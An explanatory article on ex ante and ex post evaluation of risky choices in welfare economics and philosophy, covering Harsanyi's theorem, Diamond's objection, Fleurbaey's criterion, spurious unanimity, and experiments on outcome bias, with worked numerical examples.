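# Ex ante and ex post evaluation of risky choices

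## Judging a gamble by its prospects or by its possible outcomes

Ex ante and ex post evaluation are two ways of judging a choice whose outcome is uncertain. Ex ante evaluation starts from the chances the choice gives each person, while ex post evaluation starts from the results it could have for everybody together. The difference matters most to people who care about equality. *Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico, 2006) gives the example of a new vaccine that helps nearly everyone but kills a few people, who can't be identified beforehand. A policymaker has to decide whether it counts in the vaccine's favor that everyone runs the same risk, or whether to look only at the fact that a few people will die while the rest benefit.

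The economist Peter Diamond gave a simple example of the problem in a two-page comment in 1967. An official has one indivisible prize, and two people, Ann and Bob, have an equal claim to it. Utility is a number for how well off a person is. Whoever gets the prize has a utility of 1, and the other person has a utility of 0. The official can either give the prize to Ann or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it.

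| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift: Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gift: Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin: Ann | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Coin: Bob | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Heads and tails are the two *states of the world*, or ways things could go. A *prospect* is a list of what each person would get in each state, so the gift and the coin are two prospects. A person's *expected utility* is the average of their utility across the states, weighted by each state's probability.

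The *ex ante criterion* first works out each person's expected utility and then combines these into a social ranking. The *ex post criterion* first evaluates the whole distribution of outcomes in each state and then averages over the states. Either way, the official needs a rule for combining Ann's number with Bob's. One simple rule, which Adler and Sanchirico use, is to add the two utilities and subtract half the gap between them. Ex ante, the gift scores 1 − ½ = ½, and the coin scores 1 because the two expected utilities are equal. Ex post, one person has 1 and the other 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the coin scores ½ in each state and ½ on average, the same as the gift.

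The term "ex post" causes confusion. In everyday use, judging a decision ex post means judging it once the result is known, for example after the coin has landed tails and Bob has the prize. In social choice theory, however, the official applies the ex post criterion before the toss, using the same probabilities as under the ex ante criterion and knowing no more about the result. Adler and Sanchirico suggest that "expected social welfare" would be a better name, but they keep "ex post" because welfare economists already use it. An assessment made after learning the actual result is a *retrospective judgement*. Such judgements have their own problems, including outcome bias, and none of the theorems below are about them.

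### Harsanyi's theorem

Diamond was objecting to a theorem that John Harsanyi, also an economist, had published in 1955. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it with three assumptions:

- Each individual ranks prospects by expected utility.
- Society (or the official who judges on its behalf) also ranks prospects by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
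- Society respects *ex ante Pareto*: if everyone has higher expected utility under one prospect than another, the first is socially better. The full version also covers ties, so that society is indifferent whenever every individual is, and it counts a gain to one person at nobody's expense as an improvement.

From these Harsanyi concluded that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

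W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

with every weight positive. None of the assumptions mentions adding people's utilities together, so the result is surprising at first sight.

The argument starts from the condition on ties, which implies that society's valuation of a prospect can depend only on each person's expected utility. If a coin toss decides between two prospects, each person's expected utility for the mixture is halfway between their expected utilities for the two prospects. By the second assumption, society's value is also halfway between its values for the two, and the same reasoning applies to any other odds. The only formula that behaves this way is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

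The theorem doesn't make the weights equal, so it doesn't establish classical utilitarianism. Amartya Sen had a more basic doubt about whether the sum is a sum of welfare at all. Suppose someone is indifferent between $500 for sure and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. An economist can then assign utilities of 0, ½ and 1 to nothing, $500 and $1,000. These utilities don't establish that the second $500 does this person as much good as the first, because cubing the value of every gamble and every sure sum leaves their order unchanged. The three numbers become 0, ⅛ and 1, which makes the second step seven times the first. Choices between gambles reveal attitudes to risk, but they may reveal nothing about welfare. Mongin and Pivato think critics have exaggerated the force of this argument, since it shows only that these utilities might not measure welfare, and further axioms can connect the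 two. Diamond's objection applies either way, because it grants that the numbers measure how well off people are and that Ann's are comparable with Bob's.

With a weighted sum, the ex ante and ex post criteria always agree. Let heads have probability p. Ann gets a₁ on heads and a₂ on tails, Bob gets b₁ and b₂, and both count equally. Working person by person gives

[p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₂] + [p·b₁ + (1 − p)·b₂]

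and working state by state gives

p·(a₁ + b₁) + (1 − p)·(a₂ + b₂).

These are the same four terms, grouped differently. Suppose heads has probability ¼, and Ann gets 8 on heads and 4 on tails, while Bob gets 0 on heads and 12 on tails. Their expected utilities are 5 and 9, which add up to 14. The totals in the two states are 8 and 16, and their average, weighted by ¼ and ¾, is also 14.

This works only if Ann and Bob share the same p and each person's weight stays the same from one state to the next. People share probabilities at a roulette wheel but often don't at a racecourse. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's assumptions contradict one another when people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. The rule that subtracts half the gap breaks the second condition, because it weights the better-off person's utility by one half and the worse-off person's by one and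 a half. Under the gift, Ann is better off in both states, so the weights stay the same and the two criteria agree. Under the coin, Ann and Bob change places between heads and tails, so their weights change too. Adler and Sanchirico show that, for every rule that weights people by rank, the two criteria can diverge only if somebody's rank depends on the state.

### Diamond's objection

With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula gives both the gift and the coin a total of 1 in each state, so the official should be indifferent. Diamond disagreed, writing that the coin "seems strictly preferable to me" because it gives Bob "a fair shake". He accepted expected utility for individuals, who may reasonably care only about where they end up, but rejected it for society, which also has an interest in how it chooses. Mark Machina later described a mother who has one present for two children and would rather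 draw lots than pick. Most people understand her preference, but expected utility theory cannot accommodate it if the outcomes are described only by which child gets the present.

The example is awkward for many egalitarians, not only for utilitarians, who are often accused of ignoring distribution. *Statewise dominance* is the principle that a prospect whose outcome is better in every state is the better prospect. It is much weaker than expected utility, and few decision theorists would give it up. Suppose also that the official treats Ann and Bob alike, so that "Ann has it" and "Bob has it" are equally good. If the coin lands heads, Ann has the prize under both prospects. If it lands tails, Bob has it under the coin and Ann has it under the gift, which is equally good. So the coin and the gift are equally good in every state.

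The coin cannot be better overall, given statewise dominance. If it were better by some margin, the official could add a bonus to the gift for both people in both states, too small to close that margin. The gift with the bonus would then be better than the coin in every state but worse overall, which violates statewise dominance.

So an official who cares only about the worst-off person in each state is indifferent, as Harsanyi is, because the worst-off person has 0 whatever happens. An official who cares about the worst *expected* utility prefers the coin, which raises it from 0 to ½. Fleurbaey (2009) points out in *Assessing risky social situations* that any ex post egalitarian will be indifferent here, because the coin leads to the same unequal distribution in every state.

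Ex post egalitarians have an example of their own. Suppose that on heads both Ann and Bob win a prize, and on tails neither does. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, set this prospect beside Diamond's two and credit the philosopher John Broome with the thought that it beats the coin, because the two people end up equal. The scores are as follows:

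| | Equal-weight sum | Gap rule, ex ante | Gap rule, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both win or neither does | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Gift to Ann | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Someone may think that shared luck is better than the coin and the coin better than the gift, but none of the three columns gives that ranking. Averaging the last two columns would produce it (1, ¾, ½), and several economists have proposed compromises of roughly this kind. Fleurbaey objects that a compromise can have the faults of both the measures it combines.

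### The lottery of birth

Harsanyi had more than one reply. The simplest is that a lottery creates no equality, since the final allocation is still 1–0 or 0–1. This is true, but Diamond never denied it. Segal lists the reply among the counterarguments in *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*.

A more interesting reply, from 1975, is that Ann and Bob have already been through what Harsanyi called the "great lottery of life", which settled their talents, their parents and much of their luck, and there is no reason to think an official's coin is any fairer. The formal version of the argument imagines an impartial observer who has an equal chance of turning out to be Ann or Bob. The gift gives Ann 1 and Bob 0, so it is worth ½ to the observer. The coin gives the observer a half chance of the prize whoever they turn out to be, so it is also worth ½. From the observer's position, Diamond's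 two prospects are therefore the same.

Harsanyi's argument only works if the observer treats luck about who one is and luck about what happens as interchangeable. Grant, Kajii, Polak and Safra argued in 2010 that an impartial observer need not treat them that way, and Mongin and Pivato accept this as an answer to Harsanyi. An observer who would rather face a risk over outcomes than a risk over identities will choose the coin.

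Drawing lots also has a practical use, which is to prevent partiality. In 1841, after a shipwreck, a seaman called Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Baldwin, the judge at his trial, held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because nothing else guards against partiality. Telling the passengers that they had already had their chance at birth would not have prevented the crew from being partial. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) discusses the case and rightly separates this argument from the argument about fairness. A utilitarian could accept it too, since corrupt or prejudiced officials cause harm that utilitarians already count.

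### Fair treatment as part of the outcome

Broome proposed keeping expected utility and describing the outcomes more fully. For Bob, losing a fair toss is different from losing because the official never considered him. Suppose being passed over lowers his utility by 0.2 (an invented figure). The gift now gives Ann 1 and Bob −0.2, a total of 0.8 in each state, while the coin toss still gives a total of 1. The toss is therefore better by Harsanyi's formula, and because it is better in every state, it is also better by statewise dominance. Fleurbaey reads Diamond's example in a similar way, arguing that if the toss makes things better, the original utilities left out something relevant.

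Anyone can defend any preference by adding an item to the outcome, so the item needs some independent justification, and equality of expected utilities isn't enough. Adler and Sanchirico show why with a case borrowed from Broome. An official could give the prize to the shorter of two people, and everyone can see who that is, or could investigate both family trees and give the prize to whichever person has less Jewish ancestry, which nobody knows yet. The second policy equalises expected utilities and the first doesn't, but nobody would call the second fairer. Adler and Sanchirico conclude that fairness belongs to procedures, and that a theory based only on well-being cannot account for it. This seems a good argument against the ex ante criterion as a general measure of fairness, but a weaker one against the coin, which most people consider a fair procedure.

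Bradley and Stefánsson try to supply the missing justification in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. They argue that chances can be valuable in themselves and that they have diminishing marginal value, so a half chance of the prize is worth more than half as much as the prize itself. Spreading the chances then does more good than concentrating them. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to treat the chances as part of the outcomes, as Broome would, or to give up statewise dominance.

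Broome's approach also raises a technical problem. Theorems that derive expected utility from preferences usually require the official to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. If "loses after a fair toss" counts as an outcome, the official has to rank prospects that yield it in every state, including prospects in which no toss takes place.

### Tossing the coin again

The last objection is that someone who values fair chances can never stop tossing the coin. Suppose it lands heads. The official can now give Ann the prize or toss again, which looks just like the original choice. If tossing was better then, it seems it should be better now.

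In Adler and Sanchirico's example, a coin toss decides which of two people gets a prize worth 100, and each further toss reduces the prize by 1. The official applies the gap rule ex ante. After the first toss, stopping gives one person 100 and the other nothing, for a score of 100 − 50 = 50. Tossing again gives both people an equal chance of winning 99, for a score of 99. So the official keeps tossing until 2 units remain, when stopping and tossing both score 1. By then the tosses have used up 98 units.

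Epstein and Segal answer that the official should not start afresh. Ann and Bob had equal claims before the toss, but not after it, because Ann has won. An official who tosses again on heads but would have stopped on tails gives Bob a three-quarters chance of winning and Ann one quarter. An official who would toss again on either result keeps the chances even but gains nothing by it. The official should assess a second toss by its effect on the whole plan, including the branch that did not happen.

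In their own illustration, society must distribute one indivisible unit of health and two units of money between two people. The health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and a person's first unit of money is worth 2 and the second 1. Society multiplies the two people's expected utilities, which favours equality. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. The winner ends up with 12 and the loser with 2, so each expects 7 before the toss, and the product is 49. After the toss, an official who considers only the actual outcome will abandon the plan, because keeping to it scores 12 × 2 = 24 and giving the loser all the money scores 10 × 3 = 30. An official who also considers the other outcome averages each person's utility with what that person would have had if the coin had fallen the other way. Keeping to the plan then scores 7 × 7 = 49, and abandoning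 it scores 6 × 7.5 = 45.

So the endless tossing stops, and believers in fair chances need not be inconsistent. But they must accept that a person with 2 gets no further help, even though someone else has 12, because the person with 2 had a chance of winning and lost. Adler and Sanchirico find this implausible. Once the coin has landed, the state that didn't occur has a probability of zero, and they see no reason for it to affect what anyone should get. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the loser did receive something, a real chance, and that the official would destroy its value by refusing to honour the result.

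If past chances count, the official also needs to know how far back to look. Harsanyi asked whether genetic engineers ought to reshuffle everyone's genes at random for the sake of fairness. Epstein and Segal agree with him that this would be no improvement, because if chances are counted from before birth, genes have already been assigned at random. But if the official starts counting only when picking up the prize, no random draw has taken place yet. Their model works from either starting point, and they leave the choice open.

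## When everyone prefers a gamble: two arguments against deferring to them

In Diamond's example, somebody goes without the prize whether or not the official tosses a coin. Many other gambles raise everyone's expected utility but leave the losers worse off than a safe option would have. According to ex ante Pareto, society should take such a gamble, since everyone affected would choose it. Egalitarians can object on behalf of whoever will lose. Both egalitarians and utilitarians can raise a separate objection when people want the gamble only because they disagree about the odds.

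### Deciding with full information

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) starts from the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine breast cancer screening for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits. But routine screening would have greatly helped women with undiagnosed cancer, who end up among the worst off.

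In their simplified case, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines. The first leaves both children with a considerable visual impairment. The second lets one child keep excellent vision and leaves the other severely impaired, with each child equally likely to be the one impaired.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
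|---|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine: Adam | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Equal medicine: Bill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gamble: Adam | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Gamble: Bill | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |

Ex ante Pareto favours the gamble. But suppose Teresa is an egalitarian who would choose the equal medicine if she knew that Bill was going to be the unlucky one, because she thinks raising him from 0.65 to 0.8 matters more than raising Adam from 0.8 to 1. She would choose it for the same reason if she knew that Adam was going to be unlucky. So she knows what she would choose with full information, even though she doesn't know which child will be unlucky. According to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle of full information, if you would rightly rank two options the same way in every state with positive probability, you should rank them that way before you know the state. Teresa should therefore choose the equal medicine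 now. They extend the principle to ties, so if she might reject one option with full information but would never reject the other, she should choose the other.

Teresa might defend the gamble by saying that she did the best she could for each child, and that a guardian with the same information would have asked for it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that this consent depends on ignorance. If Teresa knew that Bill would lose and his guardian didn't, she could hardly justify the gamble to Bill by saying that his guardian had wanted it. In the actual case she doesn't know which child will lose, but she knows that if both guardians were fully informed, one would object and she would side with that one.

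The principle does not apply when the best choice depends on the state. If Adam were the only patient, the gamble would be better for him in one state and the safe medicine in the other, so Teresa could simply follow his expected utility. The same is true if both children are certain to have the same outcome. The principle also allows Teresa to value fair chances by counting them as part of the outcome, as Broome proposed. She then has to decide whether 1 for one child and 0.65 for the other, after a fair chance, is better than 0.8 for each. Someone acting as the patients' agent may also have good reason to do what the patients want. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give less weight to appeals to autonomy, even when the patients are adults, because the medicine is Teresa's and she takes no decision away from them by refusing to gamble.

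All of this depends on Teresa's preference under certainty. A utilitarian prefers a total of 1.65 to 1.6 in each state, so under the principle of full information a utilitarian should choose the gamble.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises a different problem, that a person's prospects depend on how we describe that person. A doctor has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose gives a patient 10, half a dose gives 4 and no dose gives 0. The doctor knows that one of them has arrived but not which. If the first arrival gets the whole dose, Alice and Belinda each expect 5, which is better than the 4 each would get from splitting it. But described as "the first to arrive" and "the second to arrive", the same two women expect 10 and 0. The paper's preferred solution is to count a policy as better for everyone only if it is better under every such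 description. Adam and Bill's gamble fails this test, because "the child who would do worse" can expect only 0.65. A gamble in which both children always get the same outcome can still pass.

### The equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey has a criterion that draws the same line. The *equally distributed equivalent* of an unequal distribution is the utility level which, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good. One common formula for it is

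e = φ⁻¹((1/n) Σ φ(uᵢ)),

where φ is an increasing function that flattens out as utility rises, so that gains to the worse off count for more. Fleurbaey's criterion works out e in each state and then averages over the states.

If φ(u) = −1/u, then 1 becomes −1 and 0.65 becomes −1.538. Their average is −1.269, and applying the inverse function gives 0.788. This value is the same in both states, so the gamble scores 0.788, which is lower than the equal medicine's score. The next table adds a gamble in which either both children get 1 or both get 0.65.

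| | 0.8 each | One gets 1, the other 0.65 | Both get 1 or both get 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each child's expected utility | 0.8 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Fleurbaey's criterion | 0.8 | 0.788 | 0.825 |
| Expected sum of φ(uᵢ) | −2.5 | −2.538 | −2.538 |

The last row is the standard ex post egalitarian rule. It rejects even the shared gamble, which both children would want and which can't produce inequality. Fleurbaey regards this as paternalism that a concern for equality cannot justify. The rule rejects the gamble because it never reverses φ, so a curve meant to express aversion to inequality also makes the rule averse to risk.

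Whether the unequal gamble is better depends on φ. With a logarithm in place of −1/u, the equally distributed equivalent of 1 and 0.65 is 0.806, slightly above 0.8, so the gamble is better. An evaluator with this milder aversion to inequality would accept that outcome even knowing who would lose.

Three axioms lead to the criterion:

- Statewise dominance.
- Pareto for no risk: if nobody faces any risk and everyone is better off under one option, that option is better.
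- Pareto for equal risk: if everyone has the same utility as everyone else in every state, society should follow their shared expected utility.

The proof starts from Pareto for no risk, which ensures that every distribution has an equally distributed equivalent (leaving aside a technical point about continuity). By dominance, replacing the distribution in each state with its equivalent makes the prospect neither better nor worse. Everyone then faces the same risk, so Pareto for equal risk requires ranking prospects by the expected value of the equivalent.

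Ex ante egalitarianism violates the dominance axiom, and the standard ex post rule violates Pareto for equal risk. The three axioms permit aversion to inequality, but they don't require it, because plain average utility satisfies all three. The gap rule also satisfies them if its scores are halved, so that when two people have equal utilities, the score equals the utility each of them has.

### Shared and independent risks

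Fleurbaey's criterion takes account of whether people's risks are correlated. Suppose a hazard threatens two people, and a survivor has a lifetime utility of 1 and a victim 0.5 (invented figures). The hazard could kill exactly one of them for certain, give each an independent 50% chance of dying, or have a 50% chance of killing both and a 50% chance of killing neither. The expected number of deaths is one in all three cases.

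| | Chance that somebody dies | Fleurbaey's criterion, φ(u) = −1/u |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one dies | 1 | 0.667 |
| Independent risks | ¾ | 0.708 |
| Both die or neither does | ½ | 0.75 |

Each person's expected utility is 0.75 under all three hazards, so ex ante criteria rank the hazards equally, as does the standard ex post rule. Fleurbaey's criterion gives the highest priority to preventing the certain death and the lowest to preventing the hazard that kills both or neither.

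Fleurbaey doubts the common intuition that preventing the double death should come first because society should avoid catastrophes. The both-or-neither hazard offers the best chance that nobody dies, and he cites Ralph Keeney's observation that avoiding catastrophes means concentrating risk on some individuals, which is hardly equitable. He suspects that people are really worried that a large enough catastrophe would threaten the existence of later generations. His model already counts everyone relevant, including future people, but it assumes a fixed population, so it cannot measure how bad it would be if a catastrophe prevented later generations from existing.

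### People who face no risk

A drawback of the criterion is that its ranking of two options can depend on the utility of people whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose Adam faces a choice between a utility of 0.8 for sure and a gamble with equal chances of 1 and 0.65, while Bill's utility is fixed. With φ(u) = −1/u, the gamble is better if Bill has 0.8, scoring 0.803 against 0.8 for the sure option, but worse if Bill has 0.2, scoring 0.3196 against 0.32.

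In real life, the people who face no risk at all are the dead. It seems odd that a decision about a new technology should depend on how well off the Romans were. But leaving out the dead would make the evaluation depend on when it is made. Fleurbaey calls this dependence a deep failure of rationality, though he expects it to cause little trouble in practice.

One could rule out such effects with a further principle: if some people share a risk equally and everyone else is unaffected and safe, society should follow the expected utility of those who share the risk. Fleurbaey proves that this principle and dominance together lead back to a weighted sum of expected utilities. The following example, adapted from his, shows why.

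| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gambles | Ann 2, Bob 2 | Ann 2, Bob 2 |
| Ann gambles alone | Ann 4.1, Bob 2 | Ann 0.1, Bob 2 |
| Both gamble together | Ann 2.9, Bob 2.9 | Ann 0.9, Bob 0.9 |

Ann's solo gamble has an expected utility of 2.1, so by the new principle it is better than safety. Safety is better than the joint gamble, in which each person's expected utility is only 1.9, so the solo gamble should be better than the joint one. But someone who cares enough about equality prefers 2.9 each to 4.1 and 2, and also prefers 0.9 each to 0.1 and 2, so by dominance the joint gamble is better. Shrinking the margins of 0.1 produces the same contradiction for anyone with even a slight aversion to inequality.

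This result requires much weaker assumptions than Harsanyi's theorem. It doesn't assume that society maximises expected utility, and it applies Pareto to risk only where the people concerned all win or all lose together. The full-information argument doesn't rebut it, because nobody can know in advance that the risk will turn out badly for some of them. Fleurbaey answers that past generations may matter after all. A risk that could leave people worse off than their ancestors looks ominous, and avoiding it resembles familiar principles of sustainability. Rules that weight people by rank, such as the gap rule, let the living take any risk they like as long as they stay better off than the dead in every state. The answer works less well for φ(u) = −1/u, which rejected Adam's gamble when Bill had 0.2, even though Adam would have been far better off than Bill in both states.

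### When people disagree about the odds

Teresa and the guardians all agreed on the probabilities. When people disagree about probabilities, ex ante Pareto can also conflict with an ex post criterion that ignores inequality. Suppose A and B are considering a project, and each will have a utility of 0 if it doesn't go ahead.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probabilities | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
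| A's utility | 20 | −22 | 3.2 |
| B's probabilities | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| B's utility | −22 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Total utility | −2 | −2 | |

Both want the project, yet it lowers total utility in each state. The figures adapt an example from Mongin and Pivato, raising the loss from 10 to 22 to show the conflict between these preferences and total utility. With a loss of 10, the total is 10 in each state, so a utilitarian would also approve the project.

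Mongin's 1995 theorem shows that the conflict is general. Suppose A, B and society all satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice, which make it possible to derive both a person's probabilities and their utilities from their preferences. Suppose also that society respects ex ante Pareto, and that A and B rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. Then if A and B have different utility functions, they must have identical probabilities.

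To see why, write A(x) and B(x) for the two people's utilities from an outcome x. Pareto makes society's value for a prospect a weighted sum of their expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. With equal weights and the probabilities in the table, a prospect that yields x₁ in state 1 and x₂ in state 2 is worth

0.6·A(x₁) + 0.4·B(x₁) + 0.4·A(x₂) + 0.6·B(x₂).

Savage's axioms require society's value to have the form q₁·Z(x₁) + q₂·Z(x₂), with the same utility function Z in both states. But A's utility counts one and a half times as much as B's in state 1 and two thirds as much in state 2, so no single Z fits both states. Society's value can take this form only if A and B have the same probabilities or the same utilities, or if society ignores one of them.

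The contradiction remains even if society has to satisfy only statewise dominance rather than all of Savage's theory. Letting Z vary from state to state removes the contradiction, but then society's preferences no longer determine its probabilities.

### Spurious unanimity

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, blames the Pareto principle. He imagines a poor, traditional country that could have a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour at no cost to itself. Some people expect the bridge to bring in many goods and new techniques, which they want because they think the old way of life is backward. The others treasure the old way of life and expect only a few visitors and a little extra convenience. Everyone therefore supports the bridge. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) has a similar case in which supporters and opponents of an amendment both endorse a two-thirds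 rule, because each side believes it has more than two thirds of the votes.

This is *spurious unanimity*, in which people agree on a choice only because their disagreements about facts and values cancel out. Mongin argues that an observer needs reasons for a social judgement, and that a preference alone isn't a reason. The observer has to look at why people prefer the choice, and here their reasons conflict. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the agreement isn't an argument for it. One might still want to let adults bet against each other with their own money, but out of respect for their liberty, not because the bet makes society better off.

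In 2014, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a test called No-Betting Pareto. Under this test, society need defer to an agreement only if some single set of probabilities would make the choice good for everyone. In the table, the project is good for A only if the probability of state 1 is above 0.524, and good for B only if it is below 0.476. No probability meets both conditions, so the project fails the test. With the original loss of 10, any probability between one third and two thirds would make the project good for both, so it passes.

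In the best-known repair, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) apply Pareto only to prospects that depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. The principle no longer applies to A and B's project, so the contradiction disappears. Social utility then has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and society's probabilities a weighted average of individual probabilities.

That averaging is a problem when people have private information. In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2019) describe drawing a card that is red with probability 0.49, black with probability 0.49 and a joker with probability 0.02. Alice and Bob can bet together on a suit card or on the joker. Alice privately learns that the card isn't black, and Bob privately learns that it isn't red. Each now gives the joker a probability of about 0.04 and prefers to bet on a suit card.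 They have the same utilities and agree on the relevant probabilities, so under the restricted principle society should bet with them, even though their combined information implies that the card is the joker.

Mongin has another example, in which two people each draw a ball from an urn containing very few white balls, put it back and tell nobody what they saw. An observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, since the other person probably hasn't. So if both say odd, both have drawn white, and the number is even. If they heard each other's answers, they would realise this and change their minds. Agreement is therefore better evidence when people have exchanged information.

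### Separating values from beliefs

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that one theorem shouldn't settle both society's values, which are an ethical matter, and its beliefs, which depend on evidence. They apply the Pareto principle only to gambles for which differences in people's beliefs hardly matter. For example, two forecasters may disagree completely about tomorrow's temperature, but if their beliefs are reasonably smooth, both will think that a distant decimal place is about equally likely to be any digit. Because people nearly agree on the odds of such gambles, Harsanyi's reasoning applies to them. Social utility again has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities, though some of the weights may be zero, and the principle doesn't restrict society's probabilities.

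Private information causes little trouble here, because learning that tomorrow will be warm gives no one any information about the distant digits. Pivato and Tchouante have a separate principle for beliefs, which covers gambles with two possible outcomes that everyone ranks the same way. If everyone has definite probabilities, this principle again requires averaging them, and it would again give the wrong answer about the joker. But society can accept the principle about values without accepting the one about beliefs. It can then compare outcomes, but it needs another way to choose its probabilities before it can evaluate a project like A and B's.

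Recent work suggests that allowing people to be less sure of their probabilities doesn't solve the problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that two politicians can still agree spuriously when each holds the same set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. It proposes restricting the Pareto principle to cases of common taste. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, also trace the limits of earlier results to spurious unanimity. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a new impossibility theorem, which shows that even if society can treat people's beliefs flexibly, it is hard to keep the Pareto principle without ignoring somebody.

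Society could instead give up ex ante Pareto and judge every prospect ex post, using its own probabilities. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse object that there may be no final outcomes to judge, because what looks like an outcome in one description is a gamble in a more detailed one. Suppose that the 20 A gets in state 1 is A's expectation from a further gamble that yields 50 or 10, where A gives the 50 a probability of one quarter. An official who thinks 50 and 10 equally likely will replace the 20 with 30, and the total in state 1 rises from −2 to 8. If B's 20 in state 2 is also the expectation from a similar gamble, a project that was bad in both states is now good in both. A and B's expected utilities haven't changed. More detail could reverse the verdict again, and Hild, Jeffrey and Risse describe a case in which it keeps flipping. An ex post evaluator therefore has to decide how much detail to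 include, and needs a reason for that choice that doesn't depend on the resulting verdict.

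## Judging a past decision by how it turned out

A retrospective judgement, unlike the ex ante and ex post criteria, can take the actual result into account. Suppose Teresa had chosen the gamble and Bill had ended up severely impaired. Teresa knew all along that one child would lose, so learning that it was Bill gives no further reason to criticise her decision, though his guardian might well think she had decided badly. *Outcome bias* means rating a decision by its result even when the rater knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

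### Five experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, point out that it isn't always a mistake to consider the result when judging a decision. If a patient falls out of bed after a nurse has left the railing down, we may reasonably suspect that the patient was restless and that the nurse could see it. To test for bias, they had to make sure that subjects couldn't infer anything from the result about what the decision-maker knew, so they gave subjects the probabilities. This also ruled out hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event looked beforehand once we know it happened.

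In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead with the operation. Subjects rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Every subject rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even so, across all the matched pairs, decisions that succeeded scored 0.7 points higher on average.

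Baron and Hershey asked the last eight subjects whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still shown the bias. So had all four who believed they had ignored the outcome.

The second experiment used similar cases with 41 subjects and a scale from 30 to −30. Good outcomes raised ratings by 3.5 to 5 points. The experiment also tested whether this happens because a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. Subjects gave those arguments more weight after a death when the physician had made the decision, but not when the patient had, so the shift in attention can explain only part of the effect.

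People judging a medical case might suspect that the physician knew more than the questionnaire mentioned, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, and he learned the gamble's outcome whichever he chose.

| His choice | Result of the gamble | Average rating (30 to −30) |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Wins $300 | 7.5 |
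| Gamble | Wins nothing | −6.5 |
| $200 | Would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| $200 | Would have won nothing | 15.1 |

The same gamble looked mildly right after a win and mildly wrong after a loss. The man's choice to take the $200 looked wiser when the gamble would have lost than when it would have won, although he received $200 either way.

In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey told 29 subjects that the physician didn't perform the operation, had no say in who did, and knew nothing relevant that the subjects didn't. They also asked the subjects to predict the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, and discarded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count. A good outcome still raised the average rating of the decision by 2.9 points and of competence by 3.4, which are small effects on such long scales. Some who defended using outcomes seemed to think of luck as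 a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome shows the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

In the last experiment, students judged a worse decision that turned out well and a better decision that turned out badly. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, and that each would get $20 for a red card. In one version, the classmate drew first from a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. Because a red card is a reason to stay with the mystery deck and a black card is a reason to leave it, switching was a better decision after a loss than after a win. But when the classmate won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

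### The 2023 replication

Twenty people is a small sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 participants. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

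| | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician decided | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient decided | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

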